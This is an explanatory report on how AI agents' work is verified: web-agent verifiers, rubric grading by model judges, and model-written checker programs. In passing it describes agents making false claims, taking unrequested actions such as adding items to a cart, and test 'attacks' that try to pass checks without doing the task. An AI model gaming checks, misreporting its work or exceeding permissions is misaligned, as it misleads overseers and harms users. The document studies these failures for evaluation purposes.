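Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. In-house experts labelled 140 runs on WebTailBench, another Microsoft benchmark. Annotators working through Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers for agents, labelled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web. Together the two sets form CUAVerifierBench. The table shows agreement on the outcome, with the false negative rate (FNR) meaning the share of successful runs that a verifier rejects:

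| Verifier and model | Kappa (140 runs) | FPR | FNR | Kappa (106 runs) | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

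The Universal Verifier had the highest kappa on both sets and rarely accepted a failed run. But it rejected nearly a third of the successful runs, so its pass rate will tend to understate how often an agent succeeds. WebVoyager's judge, run on GPT-4o, matched the labels on only 48% of the 106 runs, compared with 85% agreement in its original test.

The samples are small. The accuracy figures imply that about 59 of the 140 runs were failures. A verifier that accepted none of those failures could still have an underlying false positive rate of up to about 0.06. About 17 of the 106 runs succeeded, so the 95% interval for the false negative rate of 0.31 is about 0.14 to 0.55.

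The 140 runs are also an easier test for the verifier, because Rosset developed it over 32 experiments by checking it against their labels, so the 106 runs are the fairer comparison. Repeated runs with identical prompts gave outcome kappas from 0.64 to 0.71, so some apparent improvements between versions may have been noise.

### Evidence handling and model strength

Switching WebVoyager's judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 cut its false positive rate on the 140 runs from 0.45 to 0.10 but raised its false negative rate from 0.24 to 0.44. With the newer model, the judge was much stricter but only somewhat better at telling good runs from bad ones. The same switch lowered WebJudge's kappa on these runs. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier's advantage comes from its design rather than the model it runs on.

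Another of their experiments suggests that the design and the underlying model both matter. When they ran the Universal Verifier on GPT-4o, its kappa on the 140 runs was 0.53, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge on the same model. The gap was also about 0.2 with GPT-5.2, so the design improves agreement whichever of the two models it uses. But on GPT-4o the Universal Verifier still accepted 36% of failed runs, so its near-zero false positive rate also depends on the stronger model.

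It is less clear how much of the design's advantage comes from better handling of screenshots. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics alone account for about half of the gain in kappa. The verifier's prompts also include the guidance on success that the in-house annotators followed, which the older judges did not have. Adding only this guidance to the WebVoyager judge's prompt would show how much of the gap it explains.

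### Annotators who changed their verdicts

A more serious problem is that the verifier's verdicts could have influenced the labels for the 106 runs. Two annotators first judged each run after seeing the verifier's rubric but not its verdict. They then read the verdict and the reasons for it, and could change their labels. The results in the table use the labels from after this second stage. Against the annotators' original labels, the verifier's outcome kappa was 0.39, and the verifier rejected 62% of the runs they had labeled successful.

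The annotators changed 34 outcome judgments, about one in six. They changed 31 of these from success to failure after the verifier flagged a problem. Only one change went against the verifier's judgment. The reported rates imply that the number of runs labelled successful fell from about 30 to about 17.

Some of these changes were clearly corrections. In one run, an agent found the names of a set of neighbourhood maps but never gave them to the user. In another, the agent was supposed to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met certain conditions, but a cheaper one was visible in its search results. The annotator who described these runs reported having given too much credit to runs that looked methodical. But the annotators read a detailed argument for only one side, so some may have deferred to it. Showing some of them an equally detailed argument for the opposite verdict would help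 measure this deference.

Rosset and colleagues say that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. For outcomes, this was true only after the annotators had seen the verifier's verdicts. Before that, the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.57, well above the verifier's 0.39. The claim holds up better for process, where the verifier's kappa with the original labels was 0.43 and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.36 to 0.45, depending on the measure.

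### How the scores change

Rosset and colleagues also rescored existing runs by Fara-7B and by an agent using GPT-5:

| Benchmark | Agent | Benchmark's own verifier | Universal Verifier, process | Universal Verifier, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 49.0% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 79.4% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 64.9% | 48.6% |
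| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 63.5% | 39.9% |

When the new verifier replaces the old judge on WebVoyager, GPT-5's success rate falls by almost 20 points and Fara-7B's by almost 37, so the gap between them grows from 16 points to 33. One would expect this if the old judge accepted most failures and so hid much of the difference between the agents. But the gap barely changes on Online-Mind2Web and shrinks on WebTailBench, so the new verifier doesn't always separate agents more clearly.

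The tasks and runs are the same, so none of the fall in scores comes from covering new tasks. The benchmark measures more only where the verifier correctly catches failures that the old judge missed. False claims are the clearest example, since an agent that reports a price it never saw has failed by almost any standard. The Universal Verifier flagged 0.42 such errors per GPT-5 run on WebVoyager and 0.82 per Fara-7B run, but these counts are its own diagnoses, and one run can contain several errors.

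Another part of the fall comes from a stricter standard. If a user asks for the highest-ranked hockey team in a conference with two divisions, the guidelines fail an agent that looked at only one division, apparently even if it names the right team. Some people would pass it because the answer was correct. Standards can also become more lenient. In a later version of WebTailBench, Awadallah and colleagues began counting a run as a success if the agent stops at a page asking for personal details it doesn't have.

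The rest of the fall may come from the verifier's mistakes. If it made errors on Fara-7B's WebVoyager runs at the rates measured on the labelled sets, the agent's true success rate would be about 49% to 55%, not 38%, which would account for 11 to 17 points of the 37-point fall. The same rates can't apply to GPT-5's runs. A verifier that rejects 31% of successful runs and passes at most 8% of failed ones can pass at most 69% of all runs, yet this one passed 71% of GPT-5's. Its error rates must therefore differ between agents, so labels for one agent's runs aren't enough to correct another's score.

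To separate these effects, reviewers could take the runs on which the two verifiers disagree and judge each by both the benchmark's original definition of success and the new guidelines. If a run fails under both, the old verifier missed a failure. If it fails only under the new guidelines, the disagreement reflects their stricter standard. If it passes under both, the new verifier made a mistake.

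In a similar, smaller check, one of Rosset and colleagues' experts reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successful, and judged 8 of them to be failures. In one, the user wanted an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose an item with a phone screenshot. If experts disagree this often, part of any judge's measured error depends on whose definition of success the tester chose.

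### Detecting side effects

Side effects are hard to put in a rubric because nobody can list everything an agent might do wrong. One user asked an agent to compare two shops' shipping options for a car part, and the agent also put the part in the cart. The Universal Verifier detected this in its separate pass over the run. An unwanted action like this almost always makes the outcome a failure, but it takes only some points off the process score, depending on how serious it is.

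Earlier judges were bad at detecting side effects. When Lù and colleagues asked a GPT-4o mini judge about them, only about 7% of its warnings were right. This is partly because side effects are uncommon. If 2% of runs have one, and a judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the other runs, only 27% of its warnings will be right.

The Universal Verifier reported between 2 and 20 side effects per 1,000 runs, depending on the benchmark and agent. The number it missed or falsely reported is unknown, because the labels in CUAVerifierBench cover only process and outcome. Database checks like LoWAgent's avoid this uncertainty on sites the designers control, but they wouldn't catch a side effect outside the database, such as an email sent through another service.

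### Choosing training data

Awadallah and colleagues used the Universal Verifier to choose training examples for Fara-1.5, a family of web agents that learn by imitating a GPT-5.4 agent's runs. They kept a run on a live website only if it had a process score of at least 0.8, scored at least 4 out of 5 for efficiency, and passed a check that the agent asked for permission before irreversible actions such as payments.

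The new model learns to copy any bad runs that the verifier accepts. False rejections mostly waste good runs, though they could leave too few examples of some kinds of task. The verifier's process verdicts had a false positive rate of 0.04 on the 140 labelled runs and 0.20 on the 106. If 70% of the GPT-5.4 agent's runs were good, bad runs would make up 2% to 11% of the training examples at these rates. Awadallah and colleagues also built artificial websites, where they compared the database before and after each run and had a judge review the changes. They report that this produced fewer wrong labels than the Universal Verifier did.

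The resulting 9-billion-parameter model did much better than Fara-7B. On WebTailBench, which uses a version of the same verifier, process success rose from 49% to 65% and outcome success from 24% to 32%. Training on runs selected by a verifier might teach a model to score well with that verifier without getting better at the tasks, and the larger gain in process success, the score used for selection, is consistent with that. But the score on Online-Mind2Web also rose, from 34% to 63%, and WebJudge, which wasn't used to select the training runs, scored that benchmark. The new model also had a stronger base model and more varied training data, so we can't tell from these results how much the verifier contributed. Some of the same researchers built the verifier and the agents, so this isn't independent evidence that the verifier works.

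### When part of the run is hidden

The Universal Verifier starts from the complete record, which a judge may not have. Long-running agents often shorten their history to save space, and an agent that delegates work to another may pass on only the result. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) tests whether losing part of the record changes a judge's verdicts. It uses about 2,200 items from four benchmarks of agents that use software tools, and each item is one run or a pair of runs to compare. Seven models judged every item with the full record, with part of it hidden, and with the hidden part restored.

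Of the verdicts that were correct with the full record, 31% were no longer correct when a single summary action or a delegation notice replaced a block of steps, and 20% were no longer correct when a marker replaced the earlier history. The marker showed only that something was missing, so the experiment shows the effect of deleting history, not of summarising it well. The records also contained only text, with no screenshots.

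A judge could lose a correct verdict by changing it to a wrong one or by abstaining. Judges that answered directly lost the fewest, 14% to 17%, but nearly all of those verdicts became wrong. Judges that first had to decide whether the evidence was sufficient lost 34% when a block of steps was hidden, but most of those losses were abstentions, and only about 11% of the originally correct verdicts became wrong. A user who can send unclear cases to a person may therefore prefer a judge that checks the evidence first, even though it loses more verdicts.

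Hiding evidence led judges to accept bad runs more often than it led them to reject good ones. On the two benchmarks with pass-or-fail labels, direct judges changed 41% of their correct rejections to acceptances, but only 7% of their correct acceptances to rejections. A plausible reason is that the hidden part contained the harmful action, so the rest of the record showed nothing wrong.

Restoring the missing steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. In a smaller test with two models, asking again without restoring anything recovered 23% to 33%, restoring only the names of the actions recovered 34% to 54%, and restoring everything recovered 74% to 83%. The details of the actions and their results clearly matter, but some of the original losses were probably due to random variation in the judges.

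Sheshanarayana and Goli suggest keeping the original steps so that a verifier can retrieve them. One of their judges could request a hidden part of the record and did so in 37% of cases. It still lost 24% to 25% of its correct verdicts when a block of steps was hidden, so access to the full record helps only if the judge requests the hidden steps when its verdict depends on them.

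## Grading open-ended work against a rubric

Two good research reports on the same question may have hardly a sentence in common, so a program can't grade them by comparing them with a stored answer. A benchmark can still score them if experts write a list of criteria for each task, a judge decides whether a report meets each one, and a program combines the verdicts:

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the report meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight. The same method works for advice, mathematical proofs and professional documents. *PaperBench* (2025) uses it to grade agents that try to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new research agent benchmark Paperbench*, the rubrics for PaperBench's 20 papers contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether the code loads the right dataset.

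### How one criterion can change the total

Suppose a user asks for a memo on whether to lease or buy a delivery van for five years, and two models each write one:

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct cost of buying | 3 | Met | Met |
| Gives the correct cost of leasing | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Mentions the lease's mileage limit | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends one option | 2 | Met | Met |
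| Score | | 80% | 70% |

Suppose the expert then adds "Warns that extra driving will cost more", also with a weight of 2. The new criterion largely repeats the one about the mileage limit, so Memo B gets credit for the same sentence twice. Memo A falls to 67% (8 of 12) and Memo B rises to 75% (9 of 12), which reverses their order.

A vague criterion makes the score depend on how the judge interprets it. If the expert had instead added "Is sufficiently thorough" with a weight of 2, Memo A would score 83% with a lenient judge and 67% with a strict one. A criterion such as "Includes fuel, insurance and repairs in both totals" would leave much less room for disagreement.

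Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected criteria from four existing benchmarks and removed about 6% of them as ambiguous or impossible to verify. For example, a judge can't tell whether a report uses the most up-to-date information unless the task specifies a date or a source. They also removed duplicates and criteria that combined several independent conditions.

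A rubric for proofs has to allow for different valid methods. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) groups the known solutions to each problem by approach and uses a separate rubric for each group, so a proof doesn't lose points for skipping the steps of another method. A rubric also has to specify how much detail a proof needs. *QEDBENCH* (2026) uses one rubric that follows the standards of an undergraduate course and another that lets the writer skip steps a specialist would find trivial, so the same proof could pass one and fail the other.

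The rule for combining criteria can matter as much as the criteria. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) scores reports on 70 consulting tasks. Each task has about 15 fixed checks, and human experts also score every report from 0 to 3 on five criteria. The checks and the expert scores each count for half of a 100-point total, but a zero on any criterion reduces the total to zero. A report that passes every check and scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0 would therefore get 0 points, when it would get 90 without that rule.

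This rule voided 41% of the reports by Claude Opus 4.6 and 10% of those by OpenAI's o3-deep-research. That probably explains much of the gap between their average scores, which were 38.5 for Claude and 61.4 for o3. When Asthana and colleagues counted only reports good enough to accept, the two models were nearly even, with nine for Claude and eleven for o3.

### How accurately judges apply a criterion

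Peng and colleagues used their filtered criteria to build RuVerBench, which tests judges on one criterion at a time. It has 2,458 items, each with a model's output, a criterion, and a human label for whether the output meets it. Of these items, 1,615 come from research reports and 843 from records of coding agents' runs. Two groups of people independently labelled every item and agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.81). The researchers then settled the disagreements by rechecking the evidence.

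The table shows the balanced accuracy of three leading judges and one small open model:

| Type of criterion | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports: format | 95.6% | 95.1% | 93.6% | 91.7% |
| Reports: numbers and dates | 93.8% | 93.3% | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| Reports: logic | 95.7% | 86.4% | 91.2% | 83.9% |
| Reports: facts | 93.8% | 91.0% | 90.3% | 86.3% |
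| Coding: requested task | 84.7% | 86.4% | 86.5% | 71.5% |
| Coding: planning | 83.7% | 92.6% | 82.7% | 74.0% |
| Coding: use of tools | 90.3% | 89.7% | 81.8% | 74.0% |
| Coding: following rules | 87.3% | 88.9% | 89.0% | 66.8% |

Gemini did best on reports, with an average of 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 did best on coding, with 89.4%. No judge was best on every type of criterion. Small differences in the coding rows mean little, because only 145 of the coding items fail their criterion. If those were spread evenly over the four types of criterion, changing the verdict on one failing item would move a score by about 1.4 points.

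Measured against the final labels, people averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding, close to the best judges. But the coding figure is an average of the hired annotators, who were selected through a pilot test and scored 94.8%, and the internal group, who scored 86.2%. A well-trained person was therefore still about five points better than the best judge, though the comparison somewhat favours people because their labels helped determine the final ones.

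Longer inputs may explain part of the lower accuracy on coding. The reports average 7,100 tokens and the coding records 49,400. Gemini's accuracy was 8 points lower on coding records than on reports, and Qwen3.5-9B's was 16 points lower, but GPT-5.4's was only 2 points lower. Coding records also differ from reports in containing failed attempts and later repairs, so these results can't isolate the effect of length. Comparing short and long coding records on the same types of criteria would be a better test.

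Peng and colleagues read the leading judges' errors and found that the judges often accepted partial evidence as enough or demanded something the criterion didn't require. In one example, the criterion required a coding agent not to reveal its hidden instructions. The agent refused to paste a secret key, but explained that a hidden rule forbade it. The judge passed the agent for protecting the key, which was a different requirement.

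GPT-5.4 tended to grade coding too strictly and reports too leniently, while Claude Opus 4.7 did the opposite. The leading judges' errors overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, that is still three to four times what independent errors would produce at the judges' error rates, so a panel would help less than the low percentages suggest.

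The effect of a stricter prompt on coding accuracy ranged from a 12-point gain for Qwen3.5-27B to a 9-point loss for Kimi K2.6. The researchers conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt, but Kimi was the strongest of the six judges in this test. The test used only a fifth of the items, which would include about 29 failed coding criteria, so much of the variation could be noise.

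### One criterion at a time or the whole answer

A judge that checks five criteria in separate calls reads the work five times. For an average coding record, that means about 250,000 tokens instead of 50,000. On reports, Peng and colleagues found that putting several criteria in one call had small and mixed effects on accuracy. On coding, every judge they tested got worse once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. Combining criteria is therefore a reasonable way to save money when grading reports, but it is risky for long records.

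A judge can also break an answer into parts within a single call. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was fully supported, partly supported or unsupported. A candidate that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. Some prompts told the judge to list the candidate's claims and check each one against the reference, some to list the reference's claims and check whether the candidate covered them, and some to do both. Others told it to apply a general rubric without listing any claims.

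The designs differed most on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that each have several correct answers. Half of the 400 candidates repeated the reference word for word, and the other half gave only some of the expected answers:

| What the judge lists | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate's claims | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Nothing (general rubric) | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
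| Both sets of claims | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |
| The reference's claims | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |

A judge that lists only the candidate's claims can find all of them true without noticing what is missing. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers when it listed only the candidate's claims, and 87% when it listed the reference's claims. Listing the reference's claims used 28% to 29% more tokens than the general rubric. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions, all the designs scored between 93% and 98.5%.

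The ASQA test suits the winning method unusually well, because the incomplete answers were made by removing what that method checks for. When Zhang labelled 60 items by hand, nine of the "incomplete" answers seemed to count as fully supported. One gave the date on which the states ratified the 13th Amendment but left out when Congress passed it. The hand labels reversed the order of the methods. GPT-4.1 got 54 items right when it listed the candidate's claims, 53 when it used the general rubric and 51 when it listed the reference's claims. These differences are tiny, but they show that the best method depends on whether an answer has to be complete or just correct.

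A rubric of expected facts works much like a list of the reference's claims. It catches omissions well, but it can penalise an answer for leaving out something the user didn't need. It also misses false statements about anything not on the list, so a rubric for reports should include a criterion about unsupported claims.

### Comparing judges with experts

*PaperBench* tested its judge against human grades for every criterion on attempts to reproduce five papers. The cheapest model that judged well was OpenAI's o3-mini, with an F1 of 0.83 at $66 per paper, or about $1,300 to grade one attempt at all 20 papers in the benchmark. Five papers are a small sample, and an F1 for single criteria doesn't show how far off the weighted totals are, because errors in opposite directions could cancel out and one error on a heavily weighted criterion could change the total a lot.

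*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, relies mainly on experts, who compare a model's document with a human professional's without knowing which is which. Asthana and colleagues note that the benchmark's rubrics only guide this comparison. An experimental automated grader makes the same kind of judgment. According to *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, the grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

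The gap is small partly because the experts often disagreed. If every comparison had a winner and chance agreement were 50%, the kappas would be only 0.32 and 0.42. The grader runs on GPT-5, and it agreed less with the experts on work by capable OpenAI models. Self-preference could explain this, but strong models' documents are also harder to tell apart from professional ones. RAND reports that its best grader for essays, biology questions and safety tests matched a small pilot group of non-experts, which is a lower standard than matching experts.

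Agreement on proofs varies widely from problem to problem. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a system based on o3-mini graded students' proofs with the rubric and the instructor's solution. The table compares its agreement with two teaching assistants to their agreement with each other, alongside the earlier figures:

| Work graded | Measure | Judge against people | People against people |
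|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports (RuVerBench) | Balanced accuracy on final labels | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Coding runs (RuVerBench) | Balanced accuracy on final labels | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| Professional documents (GDPval) | Raw agreement | 66% | 71% |
| Student proofs, subproblem A | Raw agreement | 97% to 100% | 97% |
| Student proofs, subproblem B | Raw agreement | 73% | 100% |
| Student proofs, subproblem E | Raw agreement | 33% | 93% |

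On subproblem E, the two assistants almost always agreed with each other, but o3-mini usually disagreed with both, so disagreement between people can't explain the result. An average over all the subproblems would partly hide it. A newer model might do better, but a tester should still check agreement separately for each problem.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* tested cheap current models as judges on ProofBench, a set of 435 competition proofs written by models and graded by experts. Only 21.6% of the proofs passed, so a judge that failed every proof would still agree with the experts on 78.4% of them. The cheap judges had kappas, which correct for chance agreement, of 0.61 to 0.73.

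For comparison, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) cites about 90.4% agreement on pass-or-fail grades in maths competitions. At ProofBench's pass rate, that would give a kappa of about 0.72, near the top of the judges' range. The comparison is rough because the competition figure comes from different proofs, which may have had a different pass rate.

Scores with partial credit are harder to reproduce. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, model judges scored 90 proofs from 0 to 7. Single scores from Nemotron correlated with human grades at 0.56, and averages of five scores correlated at 0.73. Combining Nemotron with a Gemini model raised the correlation above 0.8. Gemini 2.5 graded the same proofs 0.34 points higher on average than Gemini 3.1, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. Some benchmarks still use human graders, such as *GTBench* (2026), which has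 three experts grade its 11 graduate-level graph theory proofs.

### Do judges follow their rubrics?

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) argue that judges often depart from their rubrics and that the resulting rankings can look certain but be largely noise. They studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. The judge compares two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gives an overall verdict.

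Their first diagnostic, "schematic adherence", measures how well the five criterion scores predict the overall verdict. It fits the equation

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + error

where o is the overall verdict, the f's are the criterion scores and the β's are weights estimated from the data. A more flexible version adds squares and products of the scores. Adherence is the share of the variation in verdicts that the better version explains. The unexplained share was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B and 71% to 91% for DeepSeek-R1-32B.

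A judge can follow the rubric and still have a high unexplained share. The judge was prompted to decide how much each criterion matters for each request, but the equation uses the same weights for every request. Suppose correctness and style scores are unrelated and equally varied, and a judge sensibly bases its verdicts on correctness for half of the requests and on style for the other half. The equation would explain only half of the variation in those verdicts.

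Formatting problems may also have contributed. When the software couldn't read a score, it recorded a tie. This happened for 8% to 40% of DeepSeek's criterion scores, depending on the setup, but for only 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. If the overall verdict was still readable, these ties would make it look unexplained by the criterion scores.

The other diagnostic, "psychometric validity", asks whether the criteria measure different things. It averages three quantities:

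- how consistent each criterion's scores are across questions (Cronbach's alpha);
- how much more strongly each criterion relates to its own underlying factor than to the others, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1;
- one minus the average ratio of the correlations between different criteria to those within each criterion.

Feuer and colleagues found correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, so the five scores carried little more information than one. Judges may be letting a general impression decide every score. But if these are correlations between rankings of models, the cause could be the wide range of ability among the models. One set of models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, which probably writes better answers on nearly every criterion. A set of equally strong models with different weaknesses would be a fairer test of the judges.

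The researchers convert this index into an uncertainty in points by multiplying √(1 − index) by the range of the scale. Even an excellent index of 0.9 would give an uncertainty of 1.3 points on a scale from 1 to 5. That number comes from the formula, not from repeated runs, so it shouldn't be read as a margin of error.

The researchers worry that Arena-Hard Auto hides uncertainty in its rankings by reducing all the verdicts to a single rating per model. The criteria explained 99.8% of the differences in these overall ratings, although they had left much of the variation in single verdicts unexplained. Some of this change comes from averaging, though, because random errors largely cancel over 500 requests. The flexible version of the regression also has 21 coefficients, and each set had only 10 to 12 models, so if the regression used one data point per model, this version would fit perfectly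 whatever the data.

When judges scored each criterion separately, the scores changed a great deal but the order of the models stayed largely the same. This result, from one of the paper's own checks, counts against the claim that the rankings are mostly noise, because noise would have shuffled the order. More likely, the rankings are stable but measure something other than what the rubric describes.

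The first diagnostic doesn't apply to benchmarks such as *PaperBench*, which fix the weights in advance and compute the total with a formula. A judge for these benchmarks only has to grade each criterion correctly, and the RuVerBench results suggest that strong current judges usually do. The four judges in this study are much older and weaker. The second diagnostic is still useful for any rubric, because criteria whose scores always rise and fall together may be duplicates, like the ones in the van example.

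### Using rubric scores only for diagnosis

*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric but keeps it out of the benchmark score. In each of its 24 tasks, an agent receives raw data on where genes are active in a tissue and must draw a scientific conclusion. In one task, it must identify which patterns of gene activity mark the parts of a lung tumour most closely related to its metastases. The agent answers from a fixed vocabulary, and a program passes the run only if the answer matches the expected one. The best systems passed 8 of 72 runs.

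A pass rate of 11% gives little information about where the other runs went wrong. The researchers therefore wrote a rubric for each task covering the decisions any sound analysis has to get right, such as comparing the correct groups of cells. They didn't require these decisions as intermediate answers because that could reveal how to solve the task. Two Claude models and two GPT models scored 792 runs against the rubrics.

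The judges agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.93 between pairs. Runs that passed had an average rubric score of 72%, compared with 46% for runs that failed. The correlation between rubric score and passing was only 0.24, but this understates the rubric's accuracy because only 6% of the runs passed. At that pass rate, even a perfect ranking would give a correlation of about 0.5 if the scores followed a bell curve. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the pass rate, was 0.79. However, about two-thirds of the runs in the top tenth by rubric score failed.

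Using the rubric as the benchmark score would have changed the ranking. When run with the same software, Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 8 of 72 runs and GPT-5.4 passed 4, but GPT-5.4 had the higher average rubric score, at about 63% compared with 46.5%. Models' rubric scores still differed after the researchers controlled for the task and the correctness of the final answer. All four judges came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the agents based on those companies' models got the highest rubric scores. The judges may have favoured a familiar style. The researchers' own reading of 75 runs suggests another explanation, that these agents often did most of the analysis well but failed at the final decision.

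The fixed answers have drawbacks too, because they limit the benchmark to conclusions that fit its vocabulary, and an agent fails if it reaches a valid conclusion nobody anticipated. Diks and colleagues use the rubric scores to look for such cases. The runs they chose to read included failures with high rubric scores, where the official answer might be too narrow, and passes with low scores, where the agent might have guessed or used a method the rubric didn't cover.

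## Writing checks that run as programs

SWE-bench Verified scores an agent's fix for a software bug by running a fixed set of tests. If a test requires something the bug report doesn't mention, such as the exact wording of an error message, it will reject fixes that work. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, a subset that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% figure shouldn't be applied to all 500 problems, because flawed tests are one reason models often fail a problem.

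These problems had already been through an expert review. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks in 2024. They flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions and discarded 68.3% overall. SWE-bench Verified was drawn from the rest. A year later, other researchers found that the tests for 26 of its 500 problems accepted wrong fixes.

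Tests that reject valid solutions narrow the range of tasks and solutions a benchmark can score correctly. A judge that reads every solution could accept more of the valid ones, but it costs money each time and may change its verdict between runs. A model can instead write a checking program once for each task. The program is cheap to run and usually gives the same verdict on the same input, and people can read its code. But any mistake the model makes while writing it will affect every agent the benchmark scores.

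### Requirement coverage

A program can check only what the software exposes. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents*, measure how much of a task that includes:

requirement coverage = requirements tied to an executable check / all requirements extracted

In CUA-SEE, one AI agent splits a task into separate requirements and looks for each one in the data that the application can export. It then writes a check for each requirement, or reports a gap if the data can't support one. It may not substitute a weaker check, such as whether a file with the right name exists. A second agent, which can't see the checker, builds a final state that should pass, and the two agents review each other's work.

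Suppose a user asks an agent to move a budget meeting and sets five requirements:

| Requirement | What the calendar's data show | Program check |
|---|---|---|
| Move the meeting to Monday at 10:00 | The new time | Yes |
| Keep the same attendees | The list before and after | Yes |
| Attach the file "Budget v3" | The attached file | Yes |
| Explain the change tactfully | The text, but not whether it is tactful | No |
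| Don't open anyone else's calendar | Nothing | No |

Three of the five requirements have a check, so requirement coverage is 60%. An agent that meets those three and then reads a colleague's private calendar gets full marks. If the designers added a log of opened calendars, a program could check the last requirement too, and coverage would rise to 80%.

Coverage depends on the list of requirements. If the model had overlooked the rule about other people's calendars, coverage would be 75% (3 of 4), even though the program would check the same things. A check counts towards coverage even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer.

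CUA-SEE's checkers covered 92.5% of the extracted requirements across 962 tasks. On 400 runs by the model Kimi K2.6, the checkers agreed with people 84% of the time (kappa 0.64). Wang and colleagues trace the disagreements mainly to incomplete exports, missing checks, and checks that read the wrong field.

Automatic checkers make it practical to keep adding tasks. CUA-SEE took 100 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop software, and rewrote each one four times. The number of different software operations the tasks required rose from 127 to 464. This widened the benchmark's coverage only to the extent that the new checkers are correct.

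### How well models write checkers

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, had 19 models write a checker for each of 222 tasks. In 95 of the tasks, an agent has to call software functions with the right arguments. In 80 it works in a simulated service such as a bank or a shop, and in 47 it fixes code. The models saw what an agent solving the task would see, but no correct solution. Yin and colleagues then ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden solutions:

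- 222 reference solutions, one for each task;
- 1,344 valid variants, of which 840 differ only in presentation and 504 use another method;
- 2,629 ordinary errors, such as unfinished work or one wrong value;
- 798 attacks, which try to pass the check without doing the task.

The study started with 267 tasks but dropped 45 because the original benchmarks scored them incorrectly. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because its code counted skipped tests as passes. Five others had answer keys that contradicted the rules about default values, and for the remaining three, the scoring code misread test reports.

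The table gives the share of each group that the checkers handled correctly, for four leading models and one weak one. A checker that crashed or ran out of time gets no credit:

| Model that wrote the checkers | Reference solutions accepted | Presentation variants accepted | Other methods accepted | Ordinary errors rejected | Attacks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 68% | 57% | 94% | 89% |
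| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68% | 69% | 64% | 84% | 79% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 70% | 64% | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 59% | 51% | 97% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 35% | 32% | 86% | 84% |

GPT-6 Astra's checkers had the highest balanced accuracy of the 19 models, averaging 81% across tasks. The lowest average was 55%. Every model's checkers were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones.

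The checkers rejected reference solutions about as often as variants that differed only in presentation. Acceptance was lower for variants that used another method, by up to 12 percentage points for the models in the table.

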